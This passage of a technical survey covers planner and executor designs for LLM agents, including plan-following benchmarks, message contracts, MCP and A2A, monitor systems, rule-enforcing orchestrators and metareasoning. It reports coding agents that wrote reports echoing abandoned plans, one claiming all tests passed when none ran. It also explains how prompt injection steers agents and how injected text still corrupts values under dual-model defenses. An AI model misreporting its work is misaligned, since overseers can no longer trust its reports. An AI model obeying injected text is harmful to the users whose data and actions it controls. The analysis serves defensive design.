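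The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, each run with three random seeds and a limit of 24 environment steps. The tasks came from ALFWorld (134 simulated household tasks), Mind2Web (1,341 tasks on real websites), SWE-bench Verified (500 GitHub issues) and WebArena (204 tasks on sandboxed websites). A rule-based checker counted a plan as followed if it could match every checkable step to an action in the declared order, even if there were extra actions in between.

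The table shows the share of plans that the ReAct loop kept when it received them as text. Each range covers the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
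| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

Some of the figures for the longest plans rest on very few runs. Part of the decline with length is also to be expected. If an executor had the same independent chance of keeping each step, doubling a plan's length would square the share of plans kept. For an increase from 4–5 steps to 8–10, this predicts that 6–15% of plans would be kept on Mind2Web, close to the observed 9–13%. On ALFWorld it predicts 13–25%, but the loop kept almost none. Something else goes wrong with long plans on ALFWorld, and the 24-step limit may be part of the reason.

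DeepSeek-V4's success rates show how much the three conditions differed:

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan as text | Enforced, model's choice of pattern | Enforced, best single pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |

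Giving the executor the plan as text raised success by four points on ALFWorld and lowered it by two on SWE-bench Verified. The best enforced pattern, chosen in hindsight on the same tasks, nearly doubled success on ALFWorld and raised it by eight points on SWE-bench Verified, but on Mind2Web it did no better than having no plan.

When the models picked a pattern themselves, they did worse than the best single pattern in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. When Oota and colleagues shuffled a model's choices randomly among the tasks, the success rate hardly changed in any of the ten pairings they tested. The models seem to favor certain patterns, largely regardless of the task.

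### How much of the gain comes from enforcement

Search had an advantage because it made an average of 3.35 attempts per task. To measure the effect of extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran the plain ReAct loop three times on each task and had the same judge pick a run. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek-V4's score from 44.0% to 52.6%. Counting a task as solved if any of the three runs succeeded raised the score to only 60.0%, far below search's 91.8%. Extra attempts therefore explain a small part of search's gain on ALFWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, however, three ReAct runs with a judge scored 41.0%, compared with 40.0% for search.

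The patterns that don't generate rival candidates also beat the text plan on ALFWorld. DeepSeek-V4 scored 55.6% with a predefined plan, 63.3% with a sequential one and 84.0% with a hierarchical one. But besides enforcing an order, the sequential executor adds replanning, and the hierarchical one adds an orchestrator, workers and many more model calls.

The predefined executor comes closest in the study to isolating the effect of enforcement. With DeepSeek-V4, it beat the text plan by about eight points on ALFWorld and one on SWE-bench Verified, but lost to it by ten on WebArena. Gemma gained far more on ALFWorld, from 15.3% to 51.5%, so weaker models may need enforcement more. For DeepSeek-V4, most of the jump on ALFWorld probably comes from decomposition and trying alternatives rather than from preventing skipped steps.

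An agent may not finish a plan even when the plan is enforced. DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans on SWE-bench Verified had about 14 units each, and the agent completed two on average. It finished the whole plan in 0.5% of runs, but the hierarchical pattern was still its best on that benchmark.

A designer would do better to test the patterns once in a given environment and keep the best one than to build a selector that chooses a pattern for each task. Oota and colleagues estimated the most such a selector could gain by computing an oracle score, which counts a task as solved if any of the four patterns solved it. With DeepSeek-V4 on SWE-bench Verified, the oracle scored 55.2%, 11 points above the best single pattern. But the oracle gets four tries at each task, and the best pattern reached 53.8% when given three. On ALFWorld, three tries of search reached 97.8%, above the oracle's 95.3%.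 Wherever they ran this control, the oracle's lead in task success was between −2.5 and +2.7 points.

Scores given to plans before execution did little to predict whether the plans would succeed. A judge model, given only the goal, the tools and the plan, scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. DeepSeek-V4's text plans averaged 2.84 and succeeded 48% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Within any one pattern, the correlation between a plan's score and the outcome never exceeded 0.181. Most averages were near the top of the scale, which tends to weaken correlations, but a monitor that relied on these scores would still have very little information about which plans would fail.

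The figures for how often agents kept to their plans are less reliable than they look. Two people each judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35. The automatic checker's kappa with each of them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. In one run, reasonable people could differ on whether the agent kept to its plan. The plan was to take a pillow to the sofa and then come back for a second, but the agent issued commands to pick up both pillows before putting the first on the sofa and going back for the other.

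### Training a planner

Oota and colleagues used existing models without further training. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes two copies of Llama-3.3-70B for tasks on websites, one as a planner and the other as an executor. When the task is to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor reads the page's HTML and turns each step into clicks and typing.

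Plans to train on are hard to find. A model asked to write plans for websites it has never used will produce steps that don't fit them. Erdogan and colleagues therefore derived plans from successful runs. They had an existing web agent attempt a set of tasks and used a reward model to filter out the failures. For each successful run, GPT-4o then wrote a plan that the run could have been following and noted which actions belonged to which step. Since a run of about eight actions yields eight training examples for the executor but only one for the planner, they also had GPT-4o write 10,000 more tasks and plans modeled on these, and later 5,000 aimed at the kinds of task the system was failing.

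This table shows results on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks. Every result uses the fully trained executor, and each row from the fourth onward adds to the setup in the row above it.

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 23.6% |
| Trained on the benchmark's 1,113 examples | 20.6% |
| Plans from the synthetic runs added | 30.3% |
| 10,000 synthetic plans added | 39.4% |
| 5,000 targeted plans added | 43.6% |
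| Replanning after every step | 53.9% |
| Written reasoning before each plan and action | 57.6% |

Adding a bad planner lowered a trained executor's score by 13 points. The planner improved results only after it was trained on more than 10,000 synthetic plans. After that, an executor with no training reached 44.2% with the replanning planner, more than the trained executor managed alone. Replanning brought the largest gain after the synthetic plans, ten points. It lets the planner put a contributor's name into the next step once the executor has opened the contributors page, for example. This planner also had extra training data for replanning, so the gain isn't due to the change of schedule alone. Erdogan and colleagues concede that replanning after every action is slow, and suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

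### The wording of the plan

In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues kept this split between planner and executor, trained neither model, and varied the form of the plan, which could be a numbered list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode or a short narrative. The planner saw the goal and a screenshot of the first page, wrote one plan, and never revised it. The executor could then take up to 30 actions.

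Zambrano and colleagues tested only hard tasks, the 158 of 381 WebArena tasks that a baseline agent without a planner had failed in all 25 runs (five with each of five models). Three models then served as planner and executor in all nine combinations, with five runs per task and format. They split the success rate into two factors, the share of tasks solved at least once and the share of runs that succeeded on those tasks. If an agent solves a third of the tasks, each in two of five runs, the factors are 33.3% and 40%, and the success rate is their product, 13.3%.

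No plan format was best in every pairing. With GPT-4.1-mini as executor, narratives led or tied in two of the three pairings, while Qwen 2.5-VL did best with checklists in all three. Gemini 2.5 Flash, following ordinary numbered lists written by GPT-4.1-mini, solved the largest share of tasks at least once, at 10.7%. Its success rate was slightly higher when it followed its own narratives, at 5.5% compared with 5.0%. These differences amount to a few tasks, since 10.7% of 158 is 17 and most configurations solved between 5 and 15.

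Zambrano and colleagues also conclude that planning made unachievable tasks achievable, because 45 of the 158 were solved by at least one planning configuration. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the baseline had 25 attempts at each task while the planning configurations had 195 in total. A task with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 78% chance of remaining unsolved after 25 attempts and an 86% chance of being solved at least once in 195. A fresh set of runs without plans would have shown whether planning made the difference.

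Their fixed plans gave more repeatable results than an agent that rewrote its plan at every step. That agent was a single untrained model that both planned and acted, and it often repeated steps, lost track of its progress or marked subtasks complete too early. Replanning appears to help when a capable, separate planner does it, which would reconcile this result with the seemingly contradictory one from Erdogan and colleagues.

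### When planner and executor see different facts

An executor can fail even when it follows its instructions, because it and the planner disagree about the situation. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had both modules fill in the same short form about what they saw, such as where a box stood, each time a subgoal passed between them. In Sokoban and MiniGrid, two kinds of grid puzzle, the forms contradicted each other at least once in 85.0% of failed runs, while the executor ignored its subgoal in only 31.1% of them.

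A single contradiction in a long failed run may not have caused the failure. The rate of contradictions also depends heavily on how well the models read screenshots. Two copies of GPT-5.6-sol disagreed at 41.6% of handovers when they looked at screenshots, but at only 2.5% when they read the same state as text. For two copies of Claude Opus 5, the rate fell from 26.5% with screenshots to 9.6% with text. Coding agents mostly read text, so they may well disagree less often.

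The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol, as executor, subgoals that were impossible to carry out. It returned them to the planner 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 94.5% when Opus 5 supplied the relevant facts about the puzzle, but was 0.1% with random facts in the same format. Correct facts would help any agent, so this doesn't isolate the value of agreement. Another test comes closer because it added no outside information. Whenever the two forms conflicted, the harness paused the run, showed both modules the conflict and let them discuss it. Success on MiniGrid rose from 38.6% to 54.4%.

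### When to leave the plan

Agents in real use often depart from their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own repositories. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a record of actions, the agents dropped 27.7% of the planned steps on average. How far an agent departed from its plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed or removed its code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). The study sorted steps and actions into six broad types, such as reading and writing, so its measure doesn't distinguish a sensible detour from an edit to the wrong file, and the effects of the two may cancel out.

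Following a plan can make an agent fail at a task it would otherwise complete. *From Plan to Action* reports between 4 and 16 issues per model that the model consistently solved only when it had no plan, although the models may have seen some of those fixes in training. In one case, a model following the standard plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then patched and retested against it without success. With no plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

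An executor has good reason to depart from a plan when an observation contradicts one of the plan's assumptions, because the steps that depend on that assumption are no longer justified. In the faulty test example, "Swap the day and month" assumed that every caller wanted British dates. The two American failures refuted that, so it would have been wrong to carry on to the next step. A step may also become unnecessary because an earlier action already achieved its purpose. Neither a long context nor the executor's confidence justifies departing from the plan.

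Enforcing the steps of a plan that check the work matters more than enforcing the steps that produce it. When *From Plan to Action* removed validation from the plan, GPT-5 mini's success rate fell sharply, because the model had relied on validation to catch its bad patches. A harness can require the agent to run the test suite before submitting a patch, while letting it choose how to produce the patch.

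The planner also has to find out when the executor has departed from the plan. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the further an agent strayed from the original plan, the more its final report resembled that plan instead of the actions it had taken. One agent reported that all tests had passed in a session where no test runner ran. A planner that relies only on the executor's report may revise a plan the executor dropped long before, so it also needs the action log.

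## Messages, shared memory and authority

A planner can detect that the executor has dropped its plan only if their exchange shows it. Designers can define that exchange as a contract that lists what each message must contain and who checks it.

### A task order and a report

In the date repair, the controller rolls back two failed edits and sends a fresh worker to find where the locale setting gets lost. Its order to that worker might look like this:

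| Field | Content | If the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find where the British setting gets lost on its way to the parser, and fix it there | The worker may add another special case to the parser |
| Plan version | 2 (version 1, the swap, is withdrawn) | A late result from version 1 looks current |
| Allowed tools | Search and read all files, edit source files, run tests | The worker can make a test pass by editing the test |
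| Input artifacts | The failing test's output and both rejected edits | The worker may try the swap again |
| Budget | 40 model calls | A stuck worker keeps going |
| Completion test | Every date test passes, with the test files unchanged | The worker stops once the British test passes |

The harness can enforce the tool list and the budget, and it can run the completion test itself. The goal and the input artifacts only inform the worker, which may misread or ignore them.

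The worker's report needs its own fields:

| Field | Content | If the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Completed | "I've updated the calling function" could mean finished or half finished |
| Evidence | The test output, with the version of the code it came from | The controller can't tell whether the tests ran before or after the last edit |
| Artifacts | The identifier of the patch | The next worker has to find or rewrite the change |
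| Confidence | 0.8 that the fix also works for locales without tests | The controller has less to go on when deciding whether to pay for a review |
| Open questions | Two other functions also drop the locale; should they change too? | The same bug stays in two more places |

The worker shouldn't write all of this itself. The harness runs the tests, so it can attach their output and leave the worker to explain it. If the only available statuses are "completed" and "failed", a worker that needs a decision from the developer can't report that accurately.

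### What each channel loses

Free-text messages can express anything, including a doubt that a structured format has no field for. But software can't reliably check them, and a controller may treat a prediction such as "this should work now" as a test result.

A typed message has named fields with fixed types, so the harness can reject a report that lacks a status. But the message has no place for information its designer didn't foresee. Required fields can also produce meaningless answers, because a worker that must give a confidence score will give one even if it has no basis for it. The harness checks only the form of the message, so a field that marks the tests as passed is valid even if no test ran.

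With a shared store, a worker saves its patch or log under an identifier and sends only the identifier. This preserves the full record without putting it in a prompt before it is needed. Dahal and colleagues' controller works this way. The reader has to know what to look up, though, and an identifier can go stale. If it points to "the parser file" instead of one saved version, two workers may read different code under the same name. The store also holds only what someone put there. *AgentOrchestra* (2025) therefore has a memory component that records the agents' execution paths automatically, so the record doesn't depend on what workers report.

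A summary from a subagent, a worker with its own separate context, takes the least compute to read of the four, but the controller has no access to what the subagent left out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses this channel. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer defines a subagent in a text file that contains a name, a description of when to use it, its instructions and, optionally, a model and a list of tools. The subagent returns its result to the main agent without the files and search results it read.

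If the developer omits the list of tools, the subagent inherits the main agent's tools, so forgetting that field gives it more authority. The main agent's order and the subagent's result are free text, and they include a completion test or evidence only if the instructions require them. A designer can recover some of what the subagent's summary loses by requiring identifiers that let the main agent open the test output and the patch.

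### What MCP and A2A standardize

Two public protocols cover parts of such a contract. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools run by outside servers, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another.

In the current MCP specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a tool has a name, a description and an input schema, which is a formal list of fields and their types. A server may also provide an output schema. If it does, its structured results must fit that schema, and the client (the program that makes calls for the agent) should check that they do. A faulty request, such as one naming a tool that doesn't exist, causes a protocol error. A tool execution error arrives as a normal result with an error flag, and the client should pass it to the model so that the model can correct its call. For example, the error message might explain that a departure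 date was rejected because it must be in the future.

The error flag indicates whether the tool worked, not whether the task is going well. A test runner that runs the whole suite and finds two failures could reasonably leave the flag off.

The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so each request is now self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool needs a confirmation partway through, it returns a request for input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as an open database transaction, returns an identifier for the model to pass back later. The project prefers this to hidden session state because the model can see the identifier and carry it from one tool to the next. Knowing an identifier doesn't by itself give a caller permission to use it, so the specification advises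 servers that authenticate their callers to check authorization on every call.

A2A treats the other agent as opaque. As Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, the caller can't see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It sees a public card that describes what the agent can do, then exchanges messages about a task and receives the task's outputs, called artifacts. A task can be in one of nine states. Completed, failed, canceled and rejected are final, and sending a message to a task in one of these states produces an error. Two more states pause the task until someone supplies input or authorization, so a worker that needs a decision can wait for one. The remaining three are submitted, working and unspecified.

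A completed status in A2A doesn't show that the task was done well. The status record in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* has a required state, along with a message and a timestamp, but none of these shows whether anyone ran a test. Because agents are opaque to each other, the caller also can't see the other agent's action log, so it has to run its own tests on the artifact.

Neither protocol has a standard field for a plan version or a completion test. Designers can add these fields, but the sender and receiver must then agree on what they mean. MCP requires clients to treat a server's annotations about tool behavior as untrusted unless they trust the server, so an annotation that marks a tool as harmless is not enough on its own to let it run without approval.

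### How much force a monitor's message has

*Knowing When to Critique* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaCrit, a system whose monitor can comment on an answer but not rewrite it. MetaCrit makes four model calls for each question. The first writes an answer. The monitor then reads the question and the answer, and writes an assessment of whether the answer is valid and complete. A controller reads the answer and the assessment, and writes a critique. A synthesizer reads all three texts, resolves their contradictions and writes the final answer.

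The monitor's read-only status depends largely on its prompt, which instructs it to question the answer instead of supplying one. It can't delete the original answer, which reaches the synthesizer unchanged. But the synthesizer also reads the monitor's assessment directly, so a monitor that included its own answer there could still change the result.

Hou and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, partly because the benchmarks are probably in newer models' training data. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and CIAR contains 50 reasoning problems with misleading premises.

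| System | TruthfulQA | CIAR |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with step-by-step reasoning | 70.4% | 24% |
| MetaCrit without the monitor | 75.3% | 48% |
| MetaCrit without the controller | 76.6% | 42% |
| Full MetaCrit | 94.1% | 84% |

The full system costs about five times as much as a single call. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, removing the monitor lowered the score by less than two points.

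Hou and colleagues attribute the gains to separating assessment from correction. Their tests don't isolate that effect, because each ablation removes a whole model call and none keeps all four calls while letting the monitor rewrite. In their measurements on TruthfulQA, the more the monitor's text differed from the first answer, the more the final answer did too (correlation 0.46). On MMLU and a set of commonsense claims, the correlation was at most 0.04, so the monitor's message apparently had almost no influence there. Hou and colleagues also suggest switching off the controller when the right answer is already clear, citing a benchmark on stereotypes, but their own results on that benchmark are 82.1% with the controller and 79.1% without it, which is evidence for keeping it.

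*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gave the meta level a more forceful channel. The object level is a reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion parameters, and the meta level is a model with 1.5 or 3 billion. While the large model reasons, the harness goes through its text in chunks, counting words like "let" and "assume", which tend to appear in derivations, and words like "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to appear in changes of strategy. If either group's share of a chunk exceeds a threshold, the harness sends the chunk to the small model, along with the suspected type of error. It also triggers a full check after too many chunks without one.

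The small model then looks for specific faults, such as a miscalculation or a reasoning loop. If it finds one, it returns a description of the error and a suggested correction. The harness writes this advice into the large model's output one token at a time, by setting the probability of each advice token to 1. The large model can't skip the message, and its system prompt explains in advance what such messages are, but it can still disregard the advice as it continues reasoning. When the large model exceeds its budget of steps, the harness uses the same method to insert a phrase that ends the reasoning and starts the final answer.

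With the 14-billion-parameter model and the smallest monitor, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 94.2% to 95.9%, but only to 94.5% without the checks and advice. On MATH500, a harder set of 500 problems, it rose from 93.5% to 94.5%, but only to 93.8% without them. These messages therefore account for most of the accuracy gain, although the 0.7 points they added on MATH500 represent only three or four problems. Token use fell by an average of about a third across three benchmarks because the initial planning matches the reasoning strategy to the problem's difficulty and because of the forced stop. Removing the messages saved roughly another 5%.

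Forcing tokens into a model's output requires control over how the model generates text, which providers of closed models generally don't offer. The resulting trace also mixes text from the large model and the monitor, so anyone who later uses it to judge the large model's reasoning needs marks showing which sentences the monitor supplied.

### Fixed plan versions and bounded recovery

When an agent rewrites its plan during a run, its record becomes hard to interpret because nobody can tell which plan an action belonged to. Wei's Graph Harness, which turns the plan into a graph of steps, ties every result to a numbered plan version. If a worker on version 1 reports after version 2 has begun, the controller can tell that the report belongs to the old plan.

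Wei also sets the order of recovery. When a step fails, the harness first retries it unchanged, which suits a network timeout. If the retry fails, the harness may patch the step's configuration, for example to correct an access setting. The planner can write a new plan only after that. A marker on each step records how far recovery has gone. The harness rejects a patch if there has been no retry, and a new plan if any failed step hasn't been patched, even if a model recommends it.

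This prevents an agent from replanning endlessly, but it works badly for the date repair. Retrying the swap would produce the same two failures, and no change to the step's settings would correct its false assumption about the callers. Wei lists a missing dependency as a reason to replan, but also prohibits skipping levels, so the agent must retry the step and change its settings before replanning, even when the planning error is obvious. A better rule might let the agent write a new version of the plan as soon as a test result contradicts it, with a cap on the number of versions.

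Only the planner and the recovery layer read the history of failures, and its lessons reach workers only through a new plan version. This reduces the risk that an account of a failed attempt will mislead the next worker, but it makes the planner responsible for passing on what is useful. If version 2 doesn't mention the rejected edits, the new worker may repeat them.

Each step's output has to pass a check before the steps that depend on it can start. If the checks err independently, Wei argues, the chance that every output in a finished plan is correct is at least

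p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where pᵢ is the reliability of the check on step i. Ten checks with a reliability of 0.95 give 0.60. But the formula works only if pᵢ is the chance that an output is right given that it passed, and that depends on the worker as well as the check. Suppose a check passes every good patch and 5% of bad ones, and only 100 of a worker's 1,000 patches are good. The check passes those 100 and 45 bad ones, so an accepted patch is right 69% of the time, not 95%.

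### Proposing an action and authorizing it

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, tested whether it is enough to tell a planner the rules or whether something else has to enforce them. In their architecture, a language model plans for a crew of robots but can't move any of them. Only the orchestrator, a deterministic program, can do that. Before each action, it checks that:

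1. the robot has the requested skill;
2. the arguments are valid and match what the user asked for;
3. the action is the next step in the approved workflow;
4. the robot's current state allows it;
5. any value that only becomes available during the run has arrived and is valid.

The same specification produces both the rules in the planner's prompt and the rules in the checker, so the two can't drift apart.

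In the main simulation, a drone looks for a victim and a rover drives to the position the drone reports. The drone hasn't reported that position when the model writes the plan, so the model can't use the prompt to confirm the rover's destination. Liu and colleagues ran 20 scenarios and deliberately introduced a fault in eight of them, such as an unavailable robot or a corrupted position. In the table, a step is grounded if it names a real skill with valid arguments, and a false dispatch is a faulty step that the system sent to a robot.

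| Condition | Grounded steps | False dispatches |
|---|---|---|
| No list of skills | 51% | 53% |
| List of skills in the prompt | 96% | 23% |
| Skills and workflow rules in the prompt | 96% | 23% |
| Same prompt, with enforcement | 96% | 0% |

Information greatly improved the plans, but adding the workflow rules to the prompt did not reduce false dispatches. Without enforcement, all eight faulty commands were dispatched, and six moved a robot. When the drone's position report was corrupted, the planner could take an approximate position from the surrounding text and send the rover there.

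In a second test, Liu and colleagues ran identical plans with and without enforcement, so differences between plans can't explain the results. The test used mock software to represent a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Without enforcement, 9 of the 35 steps were false dispatches, and with it none were.

Better information also made some errors harder to detect. When the user asked to send a red cube to a "rooftop helipad", which wasn't a known location, the planner with no list of skills invented a skill, which any check would catch. The planner with the full list issued a command to send the cube to a real but wrong location. Because every name in that command was valid, only the second check, which compares the arguments with the user's request, could stop it.

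The 0% rate is partly a product of the test, because all eight faults were of kinds the orchestrator checks for. It can't prevent some other faults, such as a failed grasp. Liu and colleagues also made all eight missions impossible to recover, so the test measures safe refusal, not success after a fault. They ran only two trials on physical robots. Even so, the comparison supports having the harness protect the test files in the date repair instead of relying on a sentence in the prompt.

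### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

An orchestrator like this checks whether an action is allowed, but not what led the planner to propose it. Agents read web pages, emails and strangers' comments on bug reports, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the text it is supposed to process. Someone who controls part of that text can therefore steer the agent toward an action that its permissions allow, an attack known as prompt injection.

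In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern as a defense against prompt injection. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software saves the quarantined model's output in a shared store under a name, which the privileged model can use to refer to the output without reading it.

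The pattern keeps planted text from adding steps to the plan, but the text can still corrupt a value that the plan uses. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a document to the address in some meeting notes, and an outsider has altered the notes. The quarantined model extracts the wrong address, and the agent sends the document there, even though the plan itself hasn't changed.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which adds protection for values. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and applies a security policy before every tool call. In the example, the interpreter could block the message or ask the user to confirm the address. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks such as managing email and making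 bank transfers, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense.

Some of that loss is built into the design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the steps depend on text the planner can't read. The protection is also incomplete. A quarantined model can still return a misleading summary of a misleading page, and if a policy requires confirmation too often, users may start approving actions without looking.

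Code repair is a hard case for this approach because the planner learns so much from what the workers read. If a repository contains contributions from strangers, the harness could pass the planner only simple typed facts, such as how many tests failed and whether the British test passed. Those facts would be enough for the planner to abandon the swap, but not to discover that a calling function never passes on the locale. A quarantined worker could find that in the code, but its explanation would be free text, which the planner isn't allowed to read.

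## How the controller chooses the next computation

Even with good evidence and a reliable channel to its workers, a controller still has to choose what to compute next. In *Colombo* (2026), a system of agents for research on optimization, the orchestrator can deepen an approach, change methods, request verification or report its progress. Each option uses model calls that the others could have used, so the controller has to compare each option's likely benefit with the computation it requires. The standard formula for this comparison predates language models by decades.

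### The value of a computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write Russell and Wefald's value of computation (VOC) as

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | b′] − maxₐ E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c).

Here b is what the agent believes now, c is a computation such as checking a proof, and U(a) is the actual value of action a. The term with b is the expected value of the best action given the agent's current beliefs. The computation might lead to any of several new beliefs b′, each with its own best action, and the outer E averages over them. The agent performs the computation with the highest VOC. When no computation has a positive VOC, it stops computing and acts.

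A computation is therefore worth running only if its result might change what the agent does. If the agent would submit the same proof whatever a check found, the check's VOC is minus the penalty for the time and compute it uses.

The formula separates computations, which change beliefs, from actions, which change the world, but a single step by an LLM agent can do both. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent that operates graphical interfaces, where getting an observation may require a click and one tool may both return information and act on the screen. The formula may then have to account for a computation's side effects as well as the time it takes.

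### Checking a proof

Suppose a worker has produced a proof that is right with probability 0.6. A right proof is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth nothing, so submitting this proof now has an expected value of 60. A fresh attempt would be right with probability 0.3, perhaps because the worker has already used the most promising idea.

A perfect check accepts every correct proof and rejects every wrong one. If the controller runs it and requests a new attempt after a rejection, the chance of submitting a correct proof is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. Expected value therefore rises from 60 to 72. If we deduct 2 for the compute used by a check and 5 for the compute used by an attempt, the net gain is 12 − 2 − 0.4 × 5 = 8.

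Now suppose the check catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of right proofs:

| First proof | Result of check | Probability | Controller submits | Adds to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 0.48 | First proof | 48 |
| Right | Rejected | 0.12 | Fresh attempt | 3.6 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0.28 | Fresh attempt | 8.4 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 0.12 | First proof | 0 |

The total is 60, so the whole gain has gone, and the controller still has to spend computation on the check and the retries. Replacing wrong proofs adds 8.4, but replacing right ones loses 12 − 3.6 = 8.4. The formula gives the same answer. Of every 100 proofs, the check rejects 40, and 12 of those are right, so a rejected proof has a 0.3 chance of being right. A fresh attempt has the same chance, so the controller has no reason to switch after a rejection.

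More generally, let p be the chance that the first proof is right, r the chance that a retry is right, d the share of errors the check catches and f the share of right proofs it wrongly rejects. Checking and retrying pays, before costs, only if

d / f > p(1 − r) / ((1 − p)r).

With p = 0.6 and r = 0.3, the right-hand side is 3.5, which is also 0.7 / 0.2. Halving the false rejections to 10% would make the check worth 4.2.

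A check can also weaken the work it checks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a chain of agents in which each step after the first divides a fixed token budget among a summary of earlier work, the new work, a check and one retry. The check and the retry leave fewer tokens for the new work, so the share of errors the check catches isn't enough to determine whether the check is worthwhile.

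### Looking one step ahead

Calculating the exact value of computation (VOC) requires considering every computation that might follow, which is rarely feasible. Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) simplified the problem by valuing each computation as if it were the last.

That assumption fails badly in the proof example, even with the perfect check. If nothing can follow the check, it is worth nothing, because the controller may as well submit the proof whatever the result. A wrong proof scores no worse than an empty page. A retry by itself is also worth nothing, because the controller can't tell which proof is right and would submit the first. A controller that looks one step ahead would therefore submit at once and miss the 12 points that the check and the retry are worth together.

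Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that, when every computation carries the same penalty, the one-step rule may stop too early but never continues when the optimal policy would stop. The rule can still be useful. Russell and Wefald showed that their assumption does not hold in general, but their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program that used the same evaluation function, while examining far fewer positions.

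*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) makes the same assumption for agents such as a Mars rover that has to plan while a sandstorm approaches. Its method recomputes the value at every step, so an agent that acts now can think again later. This wouldn't help with the proof, because submitting it ends the run. A designer could instead offer the controller "check, and retry after a rejection" as a single option, and have it estimate the value of the two steps together.

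Hay and colleagues also showed that, under an optimal policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If the only choice is between the first proof and one fresh attempt, knowing which is right would be worth 12. At a cost of 2 per computation, the optimal policy would average at most six computations.

That limit applies to the average, so a single run can exceed it. In one of their examples, an option succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and the alternative succeeds half the time. Simulated successes and failures can keep cancelling out, which returns the agent to its original uncertainty and makes another simulation worth exactly as much as before. An optimal agent can therefore use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth, because the amount it has already used doesn't affect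 whether the next simulation is worthwhile.

### The cost of deciding

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. An agent that accounts for the compute an estimate uses should first work out whether the estimate is worth making, then whether working that out is worthwhile, and so on without end.

Lin and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of planning problems, optimal metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. But it still takes appreciably more computation than planning alone, so the agent has to divide its time between planning and metareasoning. This is a new problem of the same kind, which leads to the regress. Their construction may even require the agent to solve the original problem before it can decide how long to think about it.

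Theorists disagree about how serious the regress is. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) treats it as a reason to look for a different theory of agents with limited resources. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* reviews two replies, one that weakens the norms of rationality and one that judges behavior by the deliberation that produced it.

Engineers stop the regress by fixing the top level in advance. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Wefald worked out parts of the metareasoning beforehand so that their system could estimate the effect of each computation with little compute, though nothing guarantees that such approximations are optimal. An LLM controller with a fixed deliberation routine applies the same idea more crudely. It never has to decide whether to deliberate, but it runs the whole routine every time, even when the next step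 is obvious.

### Pricing a language model's reasoning

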